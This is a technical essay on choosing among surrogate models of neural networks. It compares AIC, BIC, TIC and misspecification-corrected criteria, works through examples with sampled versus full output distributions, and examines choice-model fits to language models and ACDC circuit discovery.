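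Preferring the smaller family can also be a mistake. In one of Findley's examples, the t-th observation has a small positive mean that shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. One model fixes the mean at zero and the other estimates a constant mean. Both are wrong, and the difference in their log-likelihoods stays bounded as data accumulate because the effect fades. If the effect is large enough, the constant-mean model predicts a fresh copy of the data better at every large n, but BIC's chance of selecting it falls to zero as n grows. When the effect is three times the size at which the two models predict equally well, AIC selects the constant-mean model in about 94% of samples, while BIC selects it in about 48% at n = 10,000 and 24% at a million. Answers drawn independently from one fixed network contain no fading effect, but at any particular n some real features of the network will be about this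 small, and BIC tends to leave them out.

In Findley's other example, a one-parameter model overfits more than a two-parameter one. A time series depends on its last six values, but its correlation with each of the last three is zero. One model predicts from the value two steps back, and the other predicts from the values one and three steps back. The best coefficients are all zero, so at their best the two models predict equally well. Estimating the single coefficient adds 26.3 on the scale of squared prediction error, whereas estimating the other two adds 2.9 and 2.4. BIC selects the one-parameter model with probability approaching 1, and AIC selects the more accurate two-parameter model only 17% of the time. In Findley's simulations, such reversals occurred for some choice of lags in 577 of 1,000 randomly generated series.

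### Ties between families that are not nested

In this example, a network has two internal units, u and v, each on for half of the inputs, independently of the other. The network answers "yes" with probability 0.8 when both are on, 0.2 when both are off, and 0.5 otherwise. The best readout from u alone gives "yes" a probability of 0.65 when u is on and 0.35 when it is off. The best readout from v alone gives the same probabilities when v is on and off. Each readout has an average KL divergence of 0.051 nats from the network.

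When u and v agree, the two readouts give the same probability, so the log-likelihood difference does not change. When they disagree, the network gives either answer with probability 1/2, and the difference goes up or down by 0.62 nats. After n answers, the difference has typically drifted by 0.44√n nats, or 44 nats after 10,000 answers.

Suppose the second readout also has a third, uninformative unit. BIC's penalty for the extra weight is 4.6 nats, about a tenth of the typical drift, and BIC still selects this larger readout in about 46% of samples. More data makes this slightly worse, raising the share to 49% at a million answers. Nguyen and Hirose (2026), in *Consistency of the Bayesian Information Criterion for Model Selection*, give a similar example with two bell curves, one too narrow and one too wide, that are equally far from the truth. *Bayes factor consistency* (2016) states more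 generally that BIC is not usually consistent among non-nested models.

A penalty must grow faster than √n to settle such ties. Sin and White (1996), in *Information criteria for selecting possibly misspecified parametric models*, considered penalties of this kind, and Nguyen (2023), in *PanIC*, proves that they work under weaker conditions. Sin and White's conditions include a unique best parameter in the interior of the allowed range, with positive curvature there. Nguyen drops all of these, so the result can cover surrogates that are themselves small neural networks. With a penalty of √(n log n) per weight, the idle weight adds 303 nats at 10,000 answers, far more than the drift of 44. This is the same penalty that needed 62 billion answers to detect a real difference of 0.01 nats. Nguyen's theorem doesn't fix the constant in front of the penalty, so a researcher can lower that figure,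 but no theorem gives the right constant for a particular n.

BIC is sufficient if all the tied families share the same best distribution. Nguyen and Hirose prove this for factor analysis, which explains the correlations among many measurements by a few hidden factors. Their proof also assumes that the fit worsens at least quadratically with distance from the optimum. Under those conditions, strong consistency needs a penalty that grows faster than log log n. BIC's penalty grows fast enough, but AIC's does not. The proof doesn't cover Hannan and Quinn's criterion, because its penalty is proportional to log log n.

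If the list also contains a larger family that includes all the tied ones, they may have to share a best distribution. This happens when the larger family has a single best member and is no closer to the network than they are. In the example with u and v, the readout from both units is closer than either alone, so adding it to the list removes the tie. But a researcher who caps surrogates at one unit, or at three, excludes the larger family that would remove the tie. Exact ties are presumably rare without some symmetry or duplication in the network. Near-ties behave like exact ties until n is large enough for the difference to show, and a later section discusses how large that is.

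### Predicting well and being the most probable

BIC's growing penalty comes from Bayesian statistics. A family's marginal likelihood is the probability of the recorded answers averaged over a prior distribution for θ. The width of the prior does not depend on n, but the range of θ that fits the answers well shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. For each parameter, averaging therefore multiplies the maximum likelihood by something proportional to 1/√n, and the logarithm of that factor is −½ log n plus a constant. Multiplying by −2 gives

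BIC = −2ℓ(θ̂) + d log n.

*Model Selection Techniques* (2018) notes that, for large n, the family with the smallest BIC has the largest marginal likelihood. If the candidates have equal prior probabilities, it is also the most probable candidate given the data. AIC and TIC are instead meant to select the model that will best predict new data. *Comparing Misspecified Models with Big Data* (Li, Mallick and colleagues, 2025) describes these as two separate strands of research.

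Lv and Liu give "most probable" a meaning that still applies when every candidate is false. With equal prior probabilities, the family with the highest expected log marginal likelihood is the one whose prior-averaged distribution for the whole data set is closest to the truth in KL divergence. So BIC also concerns a KL divergence, but for this averaged distribution, whereas AIC and TIC score only the surrogate fitted to all n answers. The marginal likelihood multiplies the probabilities that a family assigns to each answer given the answers before it, so it includes the poor predictions the family makes from little data. A researcher who intends to use the fitted surrogate has little reason to care how well the family would have predicted the tenth answer from the first nine.

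Because their aims differ, AIC and BIC can select readouts with different numbers of units. Suppose the best readout from d units is 2⁻ᵈ nats from the network and counting parameters gives the right penalty. With 1,000 answers, the fitted readout closest to the network has 10 units, and the average AIC score selects it. The average BIC score selects 8 units, which leaves the fitted readout 32% further from the network. With a million answers, AIC selects 20 units and BIC selects 17, and BIC's fitted readout is 47% further from the network than AIC's.

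A criterion is efficient if the loss of the model it selects approaches the lowest loss among the candidates. *Bridging AIC and BIC* (2015) cites a 1980 result by Ritei Shibata that AIC is efficient, and BIC is not, for time series that no finite-order model describes exactly. Ding and colleagues later proved that a generalised TIC is efficient, with a proof that covers nonlinear models and many loss functions. They believe it is the first such proof for TIC. Earlier proofs for wrong models covered only AIC in regression and in autoregression, where each value depends on previous ones.

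Nguyen and Nguyen show, for a simple family of Gaussian mixtures, that the worst-case error of any criterion that is consistent for the order exceeds the best achievable by an unbounded factor as n grows. An AIC-like criterion attains the best achievable rate. Consistent criteria do worse because, as in Findley's fading mean, a penalty strong enough to exclude every useless parameter also excludes some useful ones.

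### Adding misspecification to the penalty

Lv and Liu extend both criteria to generalized linear models that may be wrong. Their generalized AIC (GAIC) has the form of TIC, with a penalty of 2 tr(H), where H = J⁻¹K. They prove the expansion behind it for fixed inputs and responses that may have different distributions. Their generalized BIC (GBIC) subtracts log det(H) from BIC's penalty.

A third criterion, GBICp, gives the families unequal prior probabilities, proportional to e⁻ᴰ, where D = ½ tr(H) is the average loss of accuracy from estimating a family's parameters. This adds tr(H) to the GBIC penalty. The table gives the penalty for a single parameter at n = 100, on the scale where the AIC penalty is 2.

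| Criterion | Penalty | K/J = 0.25 | K/J = 1 | K/J = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 2d | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| GAIC | 2 tr(H) | 0.5 | 2 | 8 |
| BIC | d log n | 4.6 | 4.6 | 4.6 |
| GBIC | d log n − log det(H) | 6.0 | 4.6 | 3.2 |
| GBICp | d log n + tr(H) − log det(H) | 6.2 | 5.6 | 7.2 |

GBIC lowers its charge for a noisy parameter, which is the opposite of what prediction requires. Lv and Liu acknowledge that its extra term is not always a penalty. GBICp avoids the problem, and it splits into three parts:

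GBICp = −2ℓ(θ̂) + (1 + log n) d + Σ (λ − 1 − log λ),

where the λ are the eigenvalues of H. The first part measures fit and the second charges for dimension. Lv and Liu call the third a penalty on misspecification. Each of its terms is zero when λ is 1 and positive otherwise, and the sum is twice the KL divergence between two bell-shaped distributions with covariances K and J.

The third part is a narrower penalty than its name suggests. It measures whether the noise in a family's estimates differs from what the family implies, while the family's distance from the network shows up mainly in the fit. The previous section's surrogate that ignored its input was badly wrong, but its penalty would be zero because K equaled J under random inputs.

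### What the simulations found

Lv and Liu tested the criteria on simulated data. In one experiment, the average of y was a cubic function of x, and the noise had a standard deviation of σ√|x|, so it was larger for inputs further from zero. The candidates were polynomials of order 1 to 6 that assumed constant noise, so all were wrong, though those of order 3 and above contained the true curve. The table shows how many times each criterion selected the cubic in 100 runs at σ = 0.25.

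| Criterion | n = 20 | n = 40 | n = 80 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 48 | 47 | 54 |
| BIC | 62 | 63 | 81 |
| GAIC | 78 | 88 | 97 |
| GBIC | 97 | 92 | 91 |
| GBICp | 94 | 98 | 99 |

The best member of every nested family from order 3 upwards is the true cubic with the same constant noise. These best members fit equally well, so the choice between families depends on the penalty. The noise is largest where x⁴ is largest, so estimating the coefficient of x⁴ requires a much larger penalty than usual. For the bell-shaped inputs that Lv and Liu used, K/J for that coefficient is about 3.4, so AIC's penalty is less than a third of the correct size. In a separate experiment with a correct model and constant noise, where the trace should equal the parameter count, AIC selected the right variables in 71 of 100 runs and GAIC in 74, again with n = 80 and σ = 0.25. The contrast is good evidence that the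 trace corrects a real error in the cubic experiment.

*Bandwidth selection with a frequency-domain version of the AIC* (2026) reports that such refinements usually perform like AIC, because the likelihood determines the choice when misspecification is most evident and the penalties differ most. That is plausible when one family is clearly closer to the truth than the others. The cubic experiment is an exception because its candidates fit equally well but differ in how noisy their parameters are.

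Another of Lv and Liu's experiments resembles the choice of units for a sparse readout. The outcome depended on five variables and on the product of the first two, and the candidates were linear models without the product. Each data set had 80 observations and up to 200 variables. A sparse regression method produced a sequence of models of different sizes, and each criterion selected one. With 200 variables, the median squared prediction errors were 1.86 for both AIC and BIC, 1.79 for GBIC, 1.30 for GAIC and 1.23 for GBICp. A model fitted with only the five relevant variables had a median error of 1.17. No linear model can average below 1.06 because of the omitted product and the noise.

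These figures are weaker evidence for the misspecification correction than they look. The median AIC selection contained 14 irrelevant variables. Each is independent of everything else in the experiment, so its K/J is 1, and AIC's penalty would be right for it if it had been chosen in advance. AIC failed because the method had searched 195 irrelevant variables for the ones that happened to fit. GAIC's median selection contained only one irrelevant variable. Lv and Liu's way of estimating the trace may have made the penalty respond to the search, but their theorem covers only sets of variables fixed beforehand.

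The results were similar for logistic regression, the usual form of a sparse probe. With 1,000 variables and 200 observations, the median squared errors in the predicted probabilities were 0.151 for AIC, 0.147 for BIC, 0.121 for GAIC, 0.105 for GBICp and 0.094 for the oracle. GAIC still selected a median of 11 irrelevant variables, compared with one for GBICp.

Lv and Liu count a procedure as better if it selects more of the relevant predictors on average, which is a different goal from minimising KL divergence. In a version of the linear experiment with five additional relevant variables of moderate effect, AIC selected all ten relevant variables in 78% of runs and GAIC in only 25%. GAIC still had the lower median error, 1.81 compared with 2.06, because AIC also selected a median of 12 irrelevant variables. With 80 observations and this much unexplained variation, a variable with a true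 coefficient below about 0.12 is better left out, because estimating the coefficient adds more error than including the variable removes. A criterion meant to minimise KL divergence should drop such a variable even though the data depend on it.

### Estimating the trace

The accuracy of GAIC and TIC depends on their estimate of tr(J⁻¹K), which the previous section found to be noisy. Lv and Liu point out that this estimate can also be biased. The obvious estimate of K uses the candidate's squared residuals. If the candidate is wrong about the average answer to an input, those residuals include both its error and the noise in the answers. Overestimating K by 10% raises GAIC's whole penalty by 10%, but it changes the determinant term in GBIC by only 0.095 per parameter, which is small compared with log n.

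Their remedy is to take the residuals from a larger model, using regularisation where needed and cross-validation to limit overfitting. They then draw many bootstrap samples of n input-residual pairs. For each sample they multiply each input by its residual and sum the products, and the covariance of these sums across samples estimates K. Every GAIC result above used this estimate. GAIC still made mistakes with the smallest samples. In the cubic experiment with 20 observations and σ raised to 0.5, it selected the cubic in 72 runs, and nearly all of its misses were polynomials of too low an order.

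In *Model Selection in High-Dimensional Misspecified Models*, Basu, Feng and Lv (2014) prove that an estimator of H is consistent even when the number of available variables p far exceeds n, provided the candidate models stay small. They also add a term in log p to the dimension penalty of GBICp. In their motivating example, with 100 observations, the older GBICp selected the five relevant variables about half the time when p was 200 but failed when p was 3,200. The new version still recovered them with what they call significant probability. A term in log p makes sense as a penalty for searching, because the number of possible sets of d variables grows roughly as pᵈ, whose logarithm is d log p.

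Leave-one-out cross-validation avoids estimating the trace, though Ding and colleagues recommend their criterion as a substitute that takes less computation. They note that if the share of data held out approaches 100% as n grows, cross-validation behaves like BIC, which is typically consistent when a candidate is true but predicts less well than it could when none is. The common ten-fold version is also suboptimal for prediction in large samples, even for linear regression. Researchers who use cross-validation therefore still choose between the aims of AIC and BIC when they decide how much data to hold out.

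## What changes when the truth is a network that can be queried at will?

With ordinary data, a statistician sees only one outcome in each case. A forecaster learns whether it rained on Tuesday but never sees the true probability of rain. A researcher studying a network can read the probability it assigns to every possible answer to an input, and can run as many more inputs as time allows. Reading the probabilities makes the correct penalty for complexity smaller, and running more inputs lets real differences in fit between surrogates grow larger than that penalty.

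### Two sources of noise in K

The penalty tr(J⁻¹K) depends on K, the variance of one answer's gradient at θ*. With sampled answers, this gradient varies for two reasons. Each query draws a random input from D, and the network then gives a random answer to it. The law of total variance splits K accordingly:

K = average over inputs of (variance of the gradient at that input) + variance over inputs of (average gradient at that input).

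A researcher who reads the full output distribution replaces log q(y|x) for one sampled answer with its average over all answers, Σ p(y|x) log q(y|x). The expected value is the same, so θ* and J do not change. But the gradient at each input is now an average over answers, so the first part of K disappears.

In regression, *Models as Approximations I* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2014) separates what a fitted line misses into noise, the scatter of outcomes at a given input, and nonlinearity, the gap between the average outcome and the line. The paper shows that slope estimates vary from sample to sample "even in the complete absence of error", because each random set of inputs covers different parts of the curve. *Models as Approximations II* (Buja, Berk and colleagues, 2016) extends the split to parametric regression in general. A researcher can compute both parts for a network, but they are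 hard to tell apart in ordinary data, which seldom include several outcomes at exactly the same input.

The same arithmetic appears in knowledge distillation, which trains a small "student" network on the output probabilities of a larger "teacher". Menon and colleagues observed in 2021 that a training loss computed from the true class probabilities has lower variance than one computed from sampled labels. *Knowledge Distillation Based on Transformed Teacher Matching* (2024) points out that this follows from the law of total variance. According to *Two mathematical models of knowledge distillation* (2026), the lower variance carries over to the student, which generalises better as a result. In distillation, the teacher's probabilities are only estimates of the true ones, and *A Statistical Perspective on Knowledge Distillation* (2026) discusses imperfect teachers as a separate difficulty.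 A surrogate avoids this difficulty because the truth it should match is the network's own probabilities.

### A parameter that costs 1, or 0.19

Suppose a network outputs "yes" with probability 0.9 on half of its inputs and 0.5 on the rest, and each surrogate gives the same probability of "yes" for every input. The best surrogate gives 0.7. If the parameter is the log-odds of "yes", the gradient is 1 − 0.7 for a "yes" and 0 − 0.7 for a "no", so J is 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.21.

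| | Sampled answers | Full distributions |
|---|---|---|
| Part of K from sampling answers | 0.17 | 0 |
| Part of K from drawing inputs | 0.04 | 0.04 |
| K | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| J | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Right penalty, K/J | 1 | 0.19 |

The 0.17 is the average of 0.9 × 0.1 and 0.5 × 0.5. The 0.04 is 0.2 squared, since the network's probability is always 0.2 above or below the surrogate's. AIC's penalty is 1 in both cases, which is about five times too large with full distributions.

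The rival surrogate has a separate probability for each kind of input and matches the network exactly. Its penalty is 2 with sampled answers and zero with full distributions. For any exact surrogate, the average gradient at an input is Σ p(y|x) × (gradient of log q(y|x)), which equals the gradient of Σ q(y|x) because p and q agree. That sum is always 1, so its gradient is zero at every input and K vanishes, leaving no noise to fit. AIC would penalize a readout from three units for four parameters even if it reproduced a network's yes-or-no probabilities exactly. In that case, four inputs with suitably different activations would determine its three weights and its offset, because the log-odds at each input give one linear equation.

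So any penalty that remains once we read full distributions comes from misspecification. For yes-or-no answers, if the surrogate's errors are small and spread evenly over the inputs, the penalty per parameter is about twice the surrogate's KL divergence from the network. In the example, the divergence is 0.102 nats, so the estimated penalty is 0.20, close to the true 0.19. Similarly, a readout with 100 weights that lies 0.01 nats from the network would have a total penalty of about 2 nats, compared with AIC's 100.

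The converse fails, because a wrong surrogate can also have a penalty of zero. Suppose the network answers "yes" with probability 0.6, "no" with 0.3 and "unsure" with 0.1 on every input. A surrogate family fixes "unsure" at 0.2 and fits only the split of the remaining 0.8 between "yes" and "no". Its best member is 0.037 nats from the network, but every input leads to the same fit, so K is zero. Buja and colleagues call a fitted quantity well specified when it does not depend on how the inputs are distributed. The yes-to-no ratio here is well specified in that sense, even though the surrogate is wrong.

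The remaining penalty also depends on what the surrogate is for. If a researcher only wants it to match the network on the n inputs already run, and has read the full output distribution on each, nothing is random and no correction is needed. The same is true if D is a finite list of prompts and the researcher runs them all. The penalty corrects for generalizing from the inputs drawn to other inputs from D. *From Fixed-X to Random-X Regression* (Rosset, 2017) notes that most work on penalties of this kind treats inputs as fixed, and proves for least squares that random inputs increase both the bias and the variance of predictions.

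Some networks return a number and no probabilities. KL divergence then requires an assumed noise level σ, and the divergence between two normal distributions with that standard deviation is the squared error divided by 2σ². Halving σ quadruples every difference in fit, while AIC's penalty stays at 1 per parameter, so assuming less noise can make AIC select a larger surrogate. TIC's ranking does not depend on σ when σ is the same for all candidates, because its penalty also scales with 1/σ².

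### More queries select denser surrogates

In the 0.9/0.5 example, the exact surrogate beats the constant by 0.102 nats per input, which adds up to about 10 nats over 100 inputs and about 102,000 over a million. AIC's penalty for the extra parameter is 1 nat at any n, while BIC's is 2.3 nats at 100 inputs and 6.9 at a million. The lead is so much larger than these penalties that getting the penalty exactly right would not change the selection. With full distributions, the exact surrogate is ahead on every input, by 0.116 nats on the first kind and 0.087 on the second.

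With enough queries, the criteria also select features with much smaller effects. Suppose adding a feature brings the best surrogate 0.00001 nats closer to the network. With sampled answers and K equal to J, the feature starts to improve AIC's average score at about 50,000 queries, when its true contribution, summed over the queries, equals the half nat lost in estimating its weight. It starts to improve BIC's average score at about 620,000. With full distributions, the estimation error is smaller, so the feature is worth including after fewer queries. If K/J is 0.19 for the new weight, about 9,500 are enough.

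A large network probably has many features of this size. In this illustration, a layer has 4,096 units, and the k-th unit added to a readout lowers its best divergence by 0.1/k² nats. The table shows how many units the readout with the best average score has, assuming that answers are sampled and the correct penalty is 1 per weight.

| Queries | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14 | 5 |
| 1,000,000 | 447 | 124 |
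| 100,000,000 | 4,096 (all) | 1,071 |

The network is the same in every row. Going from 14 units to 447 brings the best readout 0.0067 nats closer to it in KL divergence, a real improvement but probably not worth 433 extra units to a reader. AIC works as intended here, since the larger readout is more accurate at a million queries. But the number of queries depends on the researcher's computing budget, which is an odd basis for deciding how long an explanation is.

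A researcher who can easily query the network can also estimate closeness more directly, by fitting each candidate on one set of inputs, running the network on a fresh set, and averaging Σ p(y|x) log[p(y|x)/q(y|x)] over the fresh inputs. This average estimates the KL divergence of the surrogate actually fitted. Like cross-validation, it works with any fitting method and doesn't require J or K. Holding data out usually leaves less for fitting, but that hardly matters when more data are so easy to generate.

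Held-out queries to a network also estimate the divergence itself, not just the ranking of the candidates, because a researcher who can read p knows the log p term that AIC and TIC omit. Even if the network returns only one sampled answer per query, with its probability, the average of log[p(y|x)/q(y|x)] over these answers estimates the divergence in nats. But held-out queries don't favour smaller surrogates. They estimate the same quantity as AIC and TIC, so with enough queries they will also select the 447-unit readout.

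A surrogate can have a small penalty and precisely estimated parameters and still be inaccurate. Swinburne and Perez (2024), in *Parameter uncertainties for imperfect surrogate models in the low-noise regime*, studied simple stand-ins for physics simulations that return almost the same result every time, much as a network returns the same probabilities. As training data accumulate, standard Bayesian regression gives very little uncertainty in the parameters, while the surrogate's errors stay as large as before. For a quadratic curve fitted to a sine wave at 100 points, even an error band of three standard deviations was much narrower than the actual errors. Their alternative finds, for each training point, the parameters that match that point exactly and fit the others as well as possible, then uses the range of these parameters as the uncertainty. For a model of tungsten with 1,596 parameters,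 the resulting bounds missed between 0.2% and 2% of held-out points, depending on the amount of training data.

### Where the penalty still matters

A single query can be expensive. If the behaviour of interest is what an agent does over several hours of work, a researcher may have only 100 runs. With sampled outcomes and K equal to J, an extra parameter must then bring the best member at least 0.005 nats per run closer to the network to offset the estimation error it adds. With a million runs, the threshold is 0.0000005. Holding out a third of only 100 runs also makes the fit noticeably less precise, so TIC or leave-one-out cross-validation is worth using.

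Some closed models return text without probabilities, so the researcher has to use sampled answers again, and both parts of K remain. Asking the same prompt several times brings the average answer closer to the full distribution, but answers to the same prompt are not independent draws from D, which is a problem for criteria that count parameters. In the 0.9/0.5 example, if the researcher asks each prompt m times, the right penalty for the constant surrogate is 0.81 + 0.19m nats over all the answers. With ten repeats that is 2.7 nats, while the AIC penalty is still 1. For a fixed number of answers, new prompts are better than repeats. A constant fitted to 1,000 prompts asked once each has an expected loss of accuracy 2.7 times smaller than one fitted to 100 prompts asked ten times each.

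Even a very large sample contains few queries relevant to a rare behaviour. Suppose a feature matters on one input in 10,000 and improves the fit by 0.1 nats there. Averaged over D, the gain is 0.00001 nats, the same as for the feature above that started to improve AIC's average score at 50,000 queries. The feature matters on only about five of those 50,000 queries, too few to trust a large-sample formula.

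Because the network will answer any prompt, the researcher can instead look for inputs that trigger the behaviour, include many more of them, and give each a smaller weight to keep the average representative of D. If such inputs make up a tenth of the sample instead of a ten-thousandth, each gets a weight of 0.001. The correct penalty for the feature's parameter also falls to 0.001, so the feature becomes worth including at about 50 queries. Those queries would include only five relevant inputs, but collecting a few hundred is now easy. AIC would still apply a penalty of 1 nat, and its average score would not favour the feature until about 100,000 queries. Selection from a weighted sample should therefore use TIC with the weights included, or held-out queries.

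### Choice models fitted to language models

Researchers already apply information criteria to networks, mostly in a field that borrows its methods from psychology. They give a language model a series of decisions, record its choices, and fit the short formulas that psychologists use to model people's choices. These formulas are surrogates in the sense used here because they predict the network's outputs, although they use the features of the task rather than the network's internal units.

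Hayes, Yax and Palminteri (2024), in *Large Language Models are Biased Reinforcement Learners*, had four language models choose repeatedly between slot machines with unknown payoffs. They fitted eight learning rules to the choices. The rules differed in whether rewards are measured relative to the alternatives, whether confirming and disconfirming outcomes have separate learning rates, and whether choices become more or less random after training. Each fit pooled 2,000 to 3,200 choices from 30 runs, so BIC's penalty was about 4 nats per parameter. In four of the five tasks, BIC selected rules with relative rewards more often than rules without them.

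They set the sampling temperature to zero, which makes a language model give its most probable answer every time. The recorded choices then contain almost no sampling noise, and nearly all of K comes from differences between prompts. The learning rules still assign probabilities strictly between 0 and 1, so their randomness represents whatever the rules miss about how the network responds to each prompt. In this case, there is no particular reason for a parameter count to be the right penalty. The surrogate also describes the network's top answers, not its output distribution.

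Marks and Vollberg (2026), in *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, collected 90 choices about gambles with small sums of money from each of 30 simulated participants per language model, and compared choice models by BIC. A version of Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory fit best for eight of the nine language models. In prospect theory, value is a curved function of gains and losses, and losses usually count for more. The fitted models predicted between 73% and 95% of choices. The fitted weight on losses ranged from 0.88 to 1.59 times the weight on gains, compared with a standard estimate of 2.25 for people.

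No candidate fitted the ninth model, Llama 4 Maverick, well. BIC would rank the candidates anyway, since it only compares them with one another. Whether a candidate wins therefore depends on its rivals, as another result in the same study shows. When the language model Kimi K2.5 could see its earlier answers, a choice model built from Kimi K2.5's own ratings of how outcomes would feel beat utility models fitted to all participants together by 408 BIC points, or 204 nats. It did not beat prospect theory fitted to each participant separately.

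In their study, they queried closed models through OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to providers and may send the same model name to different versions over time. They requested a temperature of 0.5 but could not confirm the temperature used for three of the models. With this kind of access, p itself may change between queries, and no penalty corrects for that.

Other researchers check how well the best-scoring model fits before interpreting it. *Risk Profiling and Modulation for LLMs* (2025) fits many utility functions to choices between gambles, and treats one as a description of the language model only if it predicts well. Prospect theory fails the standards of *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* (2025) for Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B, with high prediction error and little gain in likelihood over a null model. *Steering Risk Preferences in Large Language Models* (2025)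 finds that neither expected utility theory nor prospect theory captures the preferences of Gemma 2 9B, so a criterion comparing the two would select a poor description either way. *Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) calls its prospect-theory parameters "a compact behavioral summary rather than a definitive mechanism".

Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues decided against using BIC in *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (2026). They collected 90,000 choices from each of four language models playing rock-paper-scissors against simple bots. They used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and revises programs, to search for short programs that predict the choices. All the programs had the same number of fitted parameters and the same data, so BIC's penalty was the same for short and long programs. The researchers instead scored each program on held-out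 likelihood and on Halstead effort, a measure of how hard code is to understand, and selected the simplest program within 0.005 of the best held-out score.

This is the simplest-adequate rule from the first section, and it tolerates a larger loss of fit than an information criterion would. The score is roughly the average probability that a program gives to the choice made. If the best program scored 0.6, a drop of 0.005 would lower the log-likelihood by about 0.008 nats per choice, or 750 nats over 90,000 choices. BIC would accept more than 130 extra parameters for an improvement that large. The differences between the selected programs are easy to follow. The one for people tracks how often the opponent plays each move, the one for Gemini 2.5 Pro tracks how often each move follows each other move, and the one for GPT 5.1 keeps an even larger table. Wang and colleagues present the programs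 as hypotheses and do not claim that the language models compute anything similar.

### The missing test

The evidence does not extend to surrogates closer to the ones interpretability researchers use. Peltola (2018), in *Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations of Bayesian Predictive Models via Kullback–Leibler Projections*, comes close to the set-up described above. His method fits a sparse logistic model to a network's full predictive distributions near one input by minimising KL divergence. He takes this idea from projection methods in Bayesian statistics, which a later section covers. In his example, the network distinguishes handwritten 3s from 8s, and the inputs are 1,000 copies of one image with random pixels blanked out. He controls the surrogate's size with a penalty on its weights. To judge the trade-off between size and fit, he uses neither AIC nor BIC but a curve of relative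 explanatory power, the share of a trivial model's divergence that the surrogate removes. For one misclassified 8, the curve levelled off at about 0.85, and he showed the explanation at 0.8.

The nearest use of information criteria for this purpose is in materials science. *Automated Constitutive Model Discovery* (2025) generates increasingly sparse formulas for how a material responds to force, then uses AIC, BIC or cross-validation instead of a researcher's judgement to choose among them. *A Statistical-Modelling Approach to Feedforward Neural Network Model Selection* (2022) compares AIC, BIC and held-out error on neural networks, and finds that BIC recovers the right architecture far more often than the other two. But the simulated data came from a small network that was itself among the candidates, so the result does not carry over to surrogates that are all wrong.

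No one appears to have published a test comparing AIC or TIC with a sparsity rule on surrogates of a network. Such a test would take little compute. A researcher could fit readouts of every size to one layer, using sampled answers and then full distributions, select a readout with each rule at several values of n, and measure the true divergence of each selected readout on a few million fresh queries. If the calculations above are right, AIC should select readouts that are too small when they are fitted to full distributions, TIC should come closer to the best size, and both should select larger readouts as n grows.

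## Can a circuit or a sparse probe be charged by its number of parts?

In AIC, d is the number of continuous parameters fitted to the recorded answers. A test on readouts would have such parameters to count, because a readout has weights. A circuit has none, because it keeps the network's own weights. If someone draws a circuit before running any prompts, the correct penalty is therefore zero whether it has 50 edges or 5,000, as it is for any formula written down in advance.

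AIC, taken literally, always selects the whole network, because the network has no fitted parameters and is at distance zero from itself. But researchers rarely specify circuits in advance. They use data to search for them, and the search creates optimism that a count of fitted parameters doesn't include.

### What ACDC charges for an edge

Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC. The researcher supplies n prompts that elicit a behaviour, n corrupted prompts that do not, and a threshold τ. ACDC starts with the full graph and works backwards from the output. At each edge, it replaces the activation with its value on the corrupted prompt, then recomputes the mean KL divergence from the full network to the circuit. If the divergence rises by less than τ, ACDC permanently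 removes the edge.

This amounts to a greedy search for the circuit H with the smallest value of

F(H) = mean KL(network‖H) + τ × (number of edges in H).

Removing an edge lowers the second term of F by τ and raises the first by the increase in divergence, so ACDC removes an edge exactly when doing so lowers F. AIC divided by 2n is −ℓ/n + d/n. With full output distributions, −ℓ/n is the mean KL divergence plus a constant. If each edge counted as one parameter, τ = 1/n would match AIC's penalty per parameter and τ = (log n)/(2n) would match BIC's.

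The table compares these rates with three thresholds that Conmy and colleagues used. In indirect object identification (IOI), the language model GPT-2 Small must identify which of two named people receives an object. In the induction task, a two-layer network must continue a pattern that appeared earlier in the text.

| Run | n | τ | AIC's rate | BIC's rate | τ × n, in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
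| IOI, higher threshold | 50 prompts | 0.0575 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 2.9 |
| IOI, lower threshold | 50 prompts | 0.00398 | 0.020 | 0.039 | 0.2 |
| Induction | 40 sequences | 0.5623 | 0.025 | 0.046 | 22.5 |

The last column gives the penalty per edge over the whole sample, which would be 1 under AIC. The induction figure is a minimum, because one sequence can contain several scored predictions. For a third task, completing the documentation of Python functions, the researchers used thresholds of 0.095 and 0.005, which would match AIC's penalty with 11 and 200 prompts respectively. Their best-known result, a circuit for completing a date range with a later year, used 100 prompts and a threshold of 0.01585. This threshold is not comparable with AIC's 0.01, because they measured a difference between probabilities in that run, not KL divergence.

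These thresholds follow neither rate, and the algorithm doesn't tie τ to n. With τ = 1/n, a researcher with more prompts would get a larger circuit, just as AIC selected 14 units from 1,000 queries and 447 from a million. With τ fixed at 0.0575, an edge stays only if removing it raises the divergence by at least 0.0575 nats per prompt, whether the researcher has 50 prompts or 50 million. The threshold is therefore the amount of accuracy the researcher is willing to lose for each edge removed, which is closer to the tolerance in the simplest-adequate rule than to a correction for optimism. Unlike that tolerance, it doesn't limit the total divergence, because thousands of removals can each add slightly less than τ.

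### The search can miss its own target

In the Python task, ACDC with τ = 0.005 returned a circuit with 258 edges and a divergence of 0.33 nats, which makes F about 1.62. With τ = 0.095, it returned a circuit with 34 edges and a divergence of 1.2 nats. When F is computed with the 0.005 penalty per edge, this smaller circuit scores 1.37, so it is better by ACDC's own measure than the circuit ACDC found with that penalty. A circuit with 98 edges, which ACDC found while optimising a different score, has a still lower F of 1.16.

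ACDC removes one edge at a time and never revisits a decision. It therefore keeps both of two components that cancel each other, even though removing the pair would not increase the divergence. Li and Janson, in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, adjust all the edges together by gradient descent. For IOI, they found a circuit with 385 edges and a divergence of 0.220 nats. It has 52% fewer edges than the smallest ACDC circuit with a comparable divergence.

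A perfect search would still leave out some parts that matter. Conmy and colleagues built a toy network in which two attention heads feed an OR gate and either head alone can switch it on. ACDC removed one head's connection and kept the other's. This is correct by the measure F, because the smaller circuit has the same outputs, but a reader of the circuit would not learn that the other head can also switch on the gate.

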